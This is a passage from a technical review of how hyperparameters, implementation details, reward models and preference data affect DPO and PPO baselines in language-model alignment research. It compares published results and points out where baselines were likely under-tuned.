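This may be partly because losses are not comparable across β. But when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and the overall score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. (A correlation of 1 means that runs with lower loss always scored higher, and −1 means that they always scored lower.) The share of training pairs that the model ranked correctly was an excellent predictor of the overall score for the two smallest models but a poor one for the other three.

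A separate search that used validation loss as its target did somewhat better, with an average chat regret of 0.39 over 20 trials per model. But its choice for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked 16th of 18 on the chat group.

In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that the MT-Bench scores of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model varied sharply with β, even though training curves and validation results were similar. Only β = 0.01 did relatively well, and some other values left the model below its SFT starting point.

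The best learning rate and β also depend on the benchmark. The table lists the best values Mahadik and colleagues found for each Qwen3 model on Dolci.

| Model size | Best for chat | Best for static tests | Best for all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
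| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 |

For the three larger models, the best learning rate for static tests of reasoning and knowledge was five to ten times the best one for chat. A team that tuned DPO on those tests and then reported DPO's AlpacaEval score would therefore have a poorly tuned chat baseline, even if it searched in good faith.

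Many of the best settings are at the edge of the grid. The lowest β tried, 0.01, was best in most cases, so an even smaller value might have done better. The 14-billion-parameter grid included learning rates as low as 8 × 10⁻⁸, but the best one for chat was 4 × 10⁻⁷, close to the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Ivison and colleagues used.

The four chat benchmarks mostly ranked configurations similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 across the Qwen3 sizes. For pairs of static tests, the average was between −0.10 and 0.27. Such low correlations are partly to be expected from tests of very different skills, and they mean that no single static test can substitute for the others.

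Replacing the Qwen judge with Gemma 4 barely changed the chat ranking for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, where the correlations between the two judges were at least 0.90. For models with 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers of such small models are hard to tell apart.

On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four chat benchmarks ranked the nine configurations in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. Their correlations with the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, were all negative, from −0.17 to −0.42. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's single-token verdicts may be more sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt, but they did not test this. Many papers on new alignment methods report AlpacaEval 2, so a DPO baseline can look well or badly tuned depending on whether the hyperparameter search used that benchmark.

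### Settings from another model or dataset

Researchers with little compute often tune on a small model or copy settings from a paper that used different data. Mahadik and colleagues tested both shortcuts on the nine shared configurations.

The rankings of settings on chat were similar for the two smallest Qwen3 models and, less closely, for the three largest. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so settings that worked well for a small model tended to work badly for a large one.

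For the average of all eleven benchmarks, reusing the 1.7-billion-parameter model's best configuration at 4 billion parameters gave a regret of 0.997, almost the worst possible. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion, a much larger jump, gave a regret of only 0.287. Going from 4 to 14 billion gave 0.784, while going from 14 to 4 billion gave 0.251. Similar size did not ensure similar rankings across model families either. The rankings for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of −0.67.

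To test the effect of different data, Mahadik and colleagues repeated the grid with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. They kept the same SFT models and benchmarks.

| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
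| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other.

The length of the run may be a cause as well as the content of the data. One pass over UltraFeedback takes about 469 updates, against about 2,031 for Dolci, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate to change the model as much. The cause matters little to someone copying settings, since a new dataset usually changes the number of updates too. Regret is also relative to the grid, so a value of 1.00 means the worst of nine configurations, whether the loss in points is large or small.

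### What a search costs

Mahadik and colleagues used 8,454 H100 GPU-hours for training and 3,395 for evaluation. Tuning one baseline takes far less. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the nine runs on UltraFeedback took 169 GPU-hours for training and 86 for evaluation, including the intermediate checkpoints. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the total was 287 GPU-hours. Runs on Dolci need more compute because it has over four times as many pairs. One run with the 8-billion-parameter model took about 105 GPU-hours.

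Stopping weak runs early reduces the compute needed for the search. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated checkpoints throughout training and compared the ranking of runs at each checkpoint with the final ranking. After 600 updates, about 30% of a Dolci run, the rank correlations for the overall score were between 0.63 and 0.90, lowest for the largest model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the run that led at that point also finished first. For two of the three Llama models, the run that finished first was already leading after 20% of training.

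An experimenter who starts nine runs, pauses them at 30% and finishes only the best three does the equivalent of 9 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.8 full runs instead of nine. The early checkpoints came from runs whose learning rate schedule covered the full length, so the experimenter should set each schedule for a full run and pause it at 30%, rather than plan shorter runs.

No single stopping point gave a reliable ranking in every case. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat ranking at 20% of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with its final ranking, and the correlation rose to 0.72 at 30%.

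Mahadik and colleagues also simulated several search algorithms on surfaces they fitted to the finished runs. With two runs in parallel and time for eight in a row, the most consistent algorithm, CQR, beat random search by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on average. With time for only two runs in total, no algorithm detectably beat random search. For a small budget, the choice of search algorithm matters much less than searching on the right model, data and benchmark.

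### A task where the settings hardly mattered

DPO is sometimes less sensitive than this. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave accuracies of 89.72%, 89.75% and 89.69%. Raising the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered accuracy from 89.75% to 89.61%. In a later experiment with the same starting model, learning rate and β, the best checkpoint reached 90.05%, so changing these settings affected accuracy less than repeating the experiment did.

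The task probably explains this. Feng and Yang's DPO loss has no reference model, and the task has only two possible answers. If z is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, the probability of the correct label is σ(z), and the SFT loss is −log σ(z). Their DPO loss is −log σ(βz), which equals the SFT loss at β = 1. Other values of β rescale z in a loss that the model has already nearly minimized, since SFT alone reached 89.87%.

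Accuracy also depends only on which label is more likely, not on how far training has shifted the model's probabilities. A chat model writes long answers, and large shifts can change their style, length and quality. Low sensitivity on a two-label task is therefore weak evidence that default settings are safe for a chat baseline.

### Why β = 5 is not fifty times β = 0.1

Published β values can look wildly inconsistent. The recipe in *OLMo* (2024), for the first model in that series, had β = 0.1. The one in *Olmo 3* (2025) has β = 5. But the two recipes use different losses. Olmo 3's version of DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its length:

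L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. If both answers have 500 tokens, β = 5 in this loss is the same as β = 0.01 in the ordinary one. If both have 50 tokens, it is the same as 0.1, and if both have 5,000, it is the same as 0.001. Mahadik and colleagues found that β = 0.01 worked best for the ordinary loss on Olmo 3's data, which fits with β = 5 if typical answers are about 500 tokens long.

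When the two answers differ in length, no conversion of β makes the ordinary and per-token losses equivalent. Suppose the chosen answer has 500 tokens and a log-ratio of −10, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of −8. The ordinary margin is −10 − (−8) = −2, which favors the rejected answer. Per token, the log-ratios are −0.02 and −0.08, so the margin is +0.06, which favors the chosen answer. Multiplying by a positive β can't change the sign of either margin, so it can't make the two losses agree.

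In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) use separate coefficients for the two cases and warn that calibrating these coefficients numerically does not equalize the KL regularization. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses both losses in its experiments, again with β = 5 for the length-normalized one.

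The loss function also changes the effect of β. In IPO, as Kruzhilov points out, the initial gradient scales with 1/β, so lowering β makes it larger. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) allowed for such differences by searching β values from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO and from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO.

The Olmo 3 team kept β at 5 and searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. They found that more optimization improved results up to a point, which depended on the task, and then worsened them. Their final learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, they used the same loss but learning rates less than a tenth as large: 8 × 10⁻⁸ at 7 billion parameters and 7 × 10⁻⁸ at 32 billion.

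### Methods that adapt β automatically

Some DPO variants adjust β during training so the user doesn't have to find a good value. β-DPO (Wu et al., 2024) adapts β to the quality and difficulty of the data. ε-DPO (Lee et al., 2025) sets β separately for each preference pair by testing small changes to it.

Liao and colleagues compared both with ordinary DPO on four starting models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

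| Starting model | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 15.7% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 23.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 43.4% | 46.4% |

ε-DPO beat DPO by 6 to 9 points on every model, while β-DPO ranged from 3 points worse to 5 points better. MT-Bench scores for the three methods were within 0.2 points of each other on each model.

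Liao and colleagues report that they tuned each method extensively within its recommended range. DPO's recommended range comes from experience with other models and data, and the results of Mahadik and colleagues give little reason to trust it for a new combination of model and data. Part of ε-DPO's lead may therefore exist because DPO wasn't tuned well enough. And if the adaptive methods also needed tuning to reach these scores, the table isn't evidence that they work without it.

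Liao and colleagues' method, RMiPO, keeps β fixed and adapts the target margin, γ. It computes how much more strongly the chosen answer depends on the prompt than the rejected one does, and sets a smaller margin when that difference is large. They argue that γ matters most because β only rescales the gradient, but β also appears inside σ, where it helps determine which pairs still change the model. They acknowledge that RMiPO needs a reasonable β and can't make up for an arbitrarily bad one. RMiPO also has an upper and a lower bound on γ, so it doesn't reduce the number of settings.

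None of these methods chooses the learning rate, which under Adam affects step size more directly than β does. They could still save a lot of work if they make performance less sensitive to the initial β. In Liao and colleagues' setup, a run of DPO, β-DPO or ε-DPO took nearly eight hours on four GPUs, so a nine-run search would take about three days. To show that an adaptive method can replace that search, an experimenter would have to choose a learning rate and initial β in advance, run the method once on each of several new models and datasets, and compare it with DPO after a full search on each.

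## How implementation choices change PPO's results

PPO's results depend on its learning rate and KL coefficient, and also on implementation choices that often appear only in the code. Ivison and colleagues compared their PPO code with several other open-source versions on eight such choices, and all the versions agreed on only one. A comparison showing that a new method beats PPO therefore shows only that it beats the version tested.

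### What each choice does

The choice they agreed on was advantage normalization. In each batch, the program subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation:

A′ = (A − mean(A)) / sd(A)

Without this step, a batch with unusually large rewards changes the weights much more than other batches do. Adam cancels a constant difference in scale, as it does with β in DPO, but it doesn't cancel changes in scale from one batch to the next.

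Larger batches make each update less noisy, because every answer is a random sample with a single score. But "batch size" can mean either the number of answers the model writes at a time or the number used in each weight update. Ivison and colleagues raised the number written at a time from 64 to 512 and kept the number per update at 64. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1 because later updates used answers from a slightly outdated model.

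PPO can be badly unstable when the value model learns too slowly to give reliable advantages, as happened in one team's first attempt. The value model's learning rate therefore matters. If it is too low, the value estimates lag behind the policy, and if it is too high, they follow the noise in recent rewards. Some teams start training the value model before the policy. In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), for example, only the value model learns during the first 30 steps.

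A given KL coefficient holds the model closer to the reference model when rewards are small than when they are large. If every reward doubles, the coefficient must also double to keep the same balance. Reward clipping caps extreme scores so that one strange answer can't dominate a batch.

The reference model is normally frozen, but after each update some implementations move its weights slightly toward those of the model being trained, which makes it a moving average of recent models. The KL penalty then limits how fast the model being trained changes more than how far it ends up from the SFT model.

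### The same omission on dialogue and code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues started from a basic PPO with batches of 64 and added three of these techniques one after another. For dialogue, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant answers, and scored it with a reward model not used in training. For code, they trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of programming problems. The code score is the share of problems that the model solves with at least one of its programs, given five programs per problem on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests.

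| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

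The effect of omitting the three additions to PPO depends on the task. On dialogue, basic PPO achieved about 94% of the full version's gain over SFT, so a team that tested its code there would have had little reason to suspect a problem. On introductory coding problems, basic PPO scored less than half as high as the SFT model, and the three additions raised basic PPO's score by 26.4 points.

The type of reward probably explains part of this. A reward model gave every dialogue answer a graded score, but a program on APPS earned 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 has no passing program 53% of the time, while a batch of 512 has none 0.6% of the time. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the coding runs also used a larger model, longer answers and more passes over the prompts.

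Because the techniques were added in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much each would help alone. Whether basic PPO beats SFT also depends on how many programs the model writes for each CodeContests problem. With ten programs, basic PPO scored 4.3% and SFT scored 0.9%, but with 1,000, basic PPO scored lower than SFT.

### The KL coefficient

Xu and colleagues also varied PPO's KL coefficient and DPO's β. The APPS scores here are for the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, averaged over all difficulty levels.

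| KL coefficient or β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, dialogue reward | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, dialogue reward | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| PPO, APPS | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| DPO, APPS | – | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

On dialogue, doubling the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's reward by 0.089 points, more than seven times the combined gain from the three techniques. PPO's lead over DPO (β = 0.1) fell from 0.107 to 0.018. On APPS, the same doubling lowered PPO's score by 0.2 percentage points.

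Ivison and colleagues tried KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.05 and found that the best value depends on the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the average benchmark score dropped sharply as the coefficient shrank. The score was more robust with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so they lowered the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325. They suggest that a larger reward model is harder to exploit, so the policy can safely move further from the reference model.

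The best coefficient also depended on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest coefficient, where GSM8K scores had fallen. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder against them raised the scores given by AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. A PPO baseline tuned for general ability may therefore look weak in a paper that reports only AlpacaEval 2.

### What a careful reproduction found

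In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reimplemented OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts and listed 25 implementation details covering the data, models and training. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from their best model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

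Some details are easy to miss. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. Otherwise the same answer gets a different probability each time, and PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities differs from 1 before any update. The reward model is trained to score an answer only at its end marker, so an answer without one has no meaningful score, and the code gives it a fixed reward of −1.

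Dividing rewards by their standard deviation lowered the summaries' win rate only because it made them shorter. Summaries of similar length did about equally well with or without this scaling.

The reproduction also shows why one KL coefficient can't suit every reward model. Huang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 throughout, but the standard deviation of the rewards was 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The penalty was therefore about 40% stronger relative to the spread of rewards for the smaller reward model.

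Some PPO runs failed even with good settings. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and produced summaries with no spaces between the words. GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human summaries less than 20% of the time, yet both runs had higher training rewards. An experimenter who ran a single seed and checked only the reward could report such a run as the PPO baseline.

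The published recipes differ widely, even among teams that took care over PPO.

| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.05 or 0.0325 | 0.1 |
| Answers generated at a time | 512 | 64 | 512 |
| Weight updates per batch of answers | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Passes over the prompts | about 8.6 | 1 | 5 for dialogue, 16 for code |
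| Smoothing parameter, λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

Ivison and colleagues found that more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made training collapse, while Xu and colleagues trained for 16 passes on code. The two groups used different models, data and rewards, so their results don't contradict each other. But settings combined from several papers may not work together.

### PPO against DPO with the improved version

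Xu and colleagues then compared their full version of PPO with DPO and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The CodeContests score here is stricter than in the ablation because the model writes 1,000 programs per problem but only ten go on to the hidden tests.

| Task | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
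|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's lead over DPO on dialogue is less certain than the reward scores suggest. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, iterative DPO matched PPO's safety, but PPO's answers were more helpful.

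The differences are much larger on code. On CodeContests, PPO beat the best earlier result in the comparison, which was the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode's 16.4%. The DPO model wrote meaningless code fragments and solved none of the problems.

### Whether DPO was the under-tuned side

DPO scored 0.0% on CodeContests after starting from a model that scored 15.2%, which suggests that something went wrong in training. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO and searched only over the batch size. Their separate β sweep covered HH-RLHF and APPS but not CodeContests, and they report no search over the learning rate. They limited DPO to one pass over the coding data because its performance deteriorated. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from up to 16 passes, but they describe no such selection for DPO.

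With a learning rate close to zero, DPO would have left the SFT model almost unchanged and scored about 15.2%. DPO's best attainable score is therefore at least that high, apart from noise, so poor tuning accounts for at least 15.2 points of PPO's 22.4-point lead. Differences between the methods or their data can explain at most the remaining 7.2 points. A lower learning rate, a larger β or an earlier stop would have been natural things to try.

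Better settings might still not have lifted DPO above SFT. Iterative DPO used test results as feedback and still scored below SFT at all three model sizes on APPS, and changing β between 0.05 and 0.2 didn't help. DPO was also more sensitive than PPO to its starting point. Starting from a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama without SFT, DPO averaged 0.24% on APPS, against 13.8% for PPO. Poor tuning is probably the main reason DPO scored zero on CodeContests, but PPO may still have a smaller, real advantage on code.

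On dialogue, β made little difference within the range tested, but that range stopped at 0.05. Ivison and colleagues searched more widely for DPO, with β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. With the settings they chose, PPO trained on HH-RLHF averaged only 0.1 points higher than DPO across 11 benchmarks.

### PPO against simpler online methods

A third study, *Back to Basics* (2024), found the opposite order on the same dataset. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models and proposed RLOO, which has no value model. RLOO samples several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other answers from its own reward. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4.

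GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's own, which gave these win rates.

| Method | TL;DR summaries, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

With Llama, PPO trailed DPO by 30 points and RLOO by 32. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, and the judge was asked which answer was more helpful. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and used one KL coefficient per dataset in the main comparison.

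The row for vanilla policy gradient suggests that much of PPO's deficit came from its settings. PPO's smoothing parameter, λ, controls how much advantages rely on the value model's predictions instead of the actual rewards. When λ is 1, PPO uses the actual rewards, and also removing clipping and the probability ratio turns it into vanilla policy gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's reward rose steadily as λ approached 1 and that removing clipping did no harm.

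Experimenters can set λ to 1 and widen the clipping range while still using PPO, and Xu and colleagues did use λ = 1. A better-tuned PPO could therefore probably have come close to 52.3%, which would have cut RLOO's 32-point lead by about 20 points. The remaining 12 points may come from RLOO itself. RLOO also has the practical advantage of not using a value model, so experimenters can't choose a bad learning rate for one.

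Later work has mostly switched to GRPO, which also compares answers to the same prompt but divides the differences by their standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipping. On a learned preference reward, *REINFORCE++* (2025) reports scores of 46.7 for its own method with one answer per prompt and 46.8 for GRPO with four, though GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster. The comparison also includes RLOO, but not PPO.

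Leaving PPO out of a comparison avoids a badly tuned PPO baseline, but the baselines used instead can also be badly tuned. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) omits PPO and compares a new method with RLOO at the default settings of OpenRLHF, a training library. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also omits PPO. It changes the rule that limits each update and reports faster reward growth and higher final rewards than GRPO on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

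PPO can also be the better-tuned method. For mathematics and medical questions, *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes an extensive search over PPO's settings, which then became the starting point for GRPO's settings. With preference rewards, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that the best PPO model had a higher average score across nine tasks than Tulu 3 8B DPO, a strong open model. The PPO score comes from the best checkpoint across many settings, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

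Comparing only final scores can also mislead when methods end training at different distances from the reference model. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), GRPO reached a high reward with a high KL divergence on HH-RLHF, while PPO was moderate on both. A different KL coefficient could have shifted either method's balance between reward and KL divergence, so one run of each doesn't show which is better.

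*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more informative because it runs extensive sweeps for both PPO and GRPO and plots each run's reward gain against its KL divergence. The sweeps cover a 7-billion-parameter model on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia on TL;DR. The main TL;DR figure omits the two PPO runs with the highest estimated gains because their learning curves were too noisy, so even here the choice of which runs to show affects PPO's result.

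## How reward models and preference data change both baselines

A baseline with ideal settings can still score badly if it learns from poor preference pairs. PPO has a second weak point because it uses those pairs only through a reward model, which may also be poor.

### One model, fourteen datasets

Ivison and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They started from Tulu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and used 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They averaged the six category scores to get an overall score, which was 56.8 for the SFT model.

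The first experiments used DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. The overall score ranged from 51.5, with votes that Chatbot Arena users cast in 2024, to 61.0, with the better version of UltraFeedback. Depending on the dataset, DPO lowered the starting model's score by as much as 5.3 points or raised it by as much as 4.2.

Much of the spread comes from safety, where the 2024 Chatbot Arena data lowered the score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without safety, the 14 averages still range from about 49.4 to 54.8. The number of pairs explains little of the difference. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave 58.0, while SHP-2, with 500,000 pairs based on web forum votes, gave 56.9.

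Small changes in labeling also affect results. GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback answer an overall score and separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. Choosing pairs by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0.

To compare DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues took five datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained DPO on the same pairs as PPO's reward model, and trained PPO on the prompts from those pairs.

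| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five preference datasets by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant difference. But switching from the worst dataset to the best raised both methods' scores by 6.3 points, about nine times as much. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets.

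PPO's lead on UltraFeedback is also uncertain. In their batch-size experiment, Ivison and colleagues list a PPO model with the same setup at 61.7 instead of 62.2, which would reduce the lead from 1.2 to 0.7.

The averages hide differences between skills. PPO led DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within 0.7 points of each other.

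Ivison and colleagues chose their settings in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Good DPO settings often fail to transfer between datasets, so part of UltraFeedback's advantage may come from settings that happened to suit it.

### Why a better reward model may not improve PPO

Ivison and colleagues also trained four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback alone or a mix of about 260,000 preference pairs from six datasets. Before using each one in PPO, they tested it directly with RewardBench and best-of-16 sampling. RewardBench, a common benchmark, checks whether a reward model gives the better of two prepared answers the higher score. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and only the answer with the highest reward is evaluated.

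| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The broader mix raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the PPO model's overall score fell by 0.6 points. With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model raised the GSM8K score by 5 points but the overall score by only 0.6. GSM8K is one of two reasoning benchmarks, and reasoning is one of six categories, so a 5-point gain on GSM8K adds 5/12 of a point, or about 0.4, to the overall score.

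The best reward model for a PPO baseline depends on the benchmark. PPO scored lower overall with the 70B reward model trained on the mix than with either UltraFeedback reward model, but it got its best AlpacaEval 2 score with the 70B mix model, by almost 5 points.

*RewardBench 2* reports a similar pattern for 17 reward models used in PPO with Tulu 3 8B. Most of the benchmark's questions require picking the one correct answer out of four. PPO results were about equally good for matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5. Benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 sampling results much better, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

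Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced poor PPO models. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, such as a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and a Tulu policy, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. Lowering the KL coefficient didn't fix the lineage problem. Experimenters who take the top reward model from a leaderboard may therefore get a weaker PPO baseline.

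One explanation is that a benchmark tests the reward model on prepared answers, while PPO applies it to answers the current policy has just written. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark answers can be misleading when the policy's answers are very different from them. PPO can also drift toward answers the reward model overrates, while best-of-16 sampling only selects from what the SFT model already writes.

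Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, so two reward models can rank every pair correctly and still move the policy by very different amounts. At the optimum of the objective that PPO and DPO share, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(d/β), where β is the KL coefficient. With β = 0.05, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, while a difference of 0.01 multiplies them by only about 1.2.

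### An experiment with a known judge

Benchmarks and training data usually reflect different preferences, which makes it hard to tell how well an algorithm works. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, avoided this problem by using one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth, both to label the training pairs and to score the finished models.

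Sun and colleagues started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters after SFT. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several answers from the SFT model and paired the best with another chosen at random. DPO and SimPO trained on these pairs. The online methods, RLOO and RPO-bwd, instead generated four new answers per prompt during training. RPO-bwd is a new method that trains the model to match the size of the reward differences as well as their order. The study did not include PPO.

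Each online method was run twice, once with rewards from the true judge and once with rewards from a model trained on DPO's preference pairs. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on held-out prompts.

| Method | Source of rewards during training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | none | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| RLOO | true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online RPO-bwd | true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
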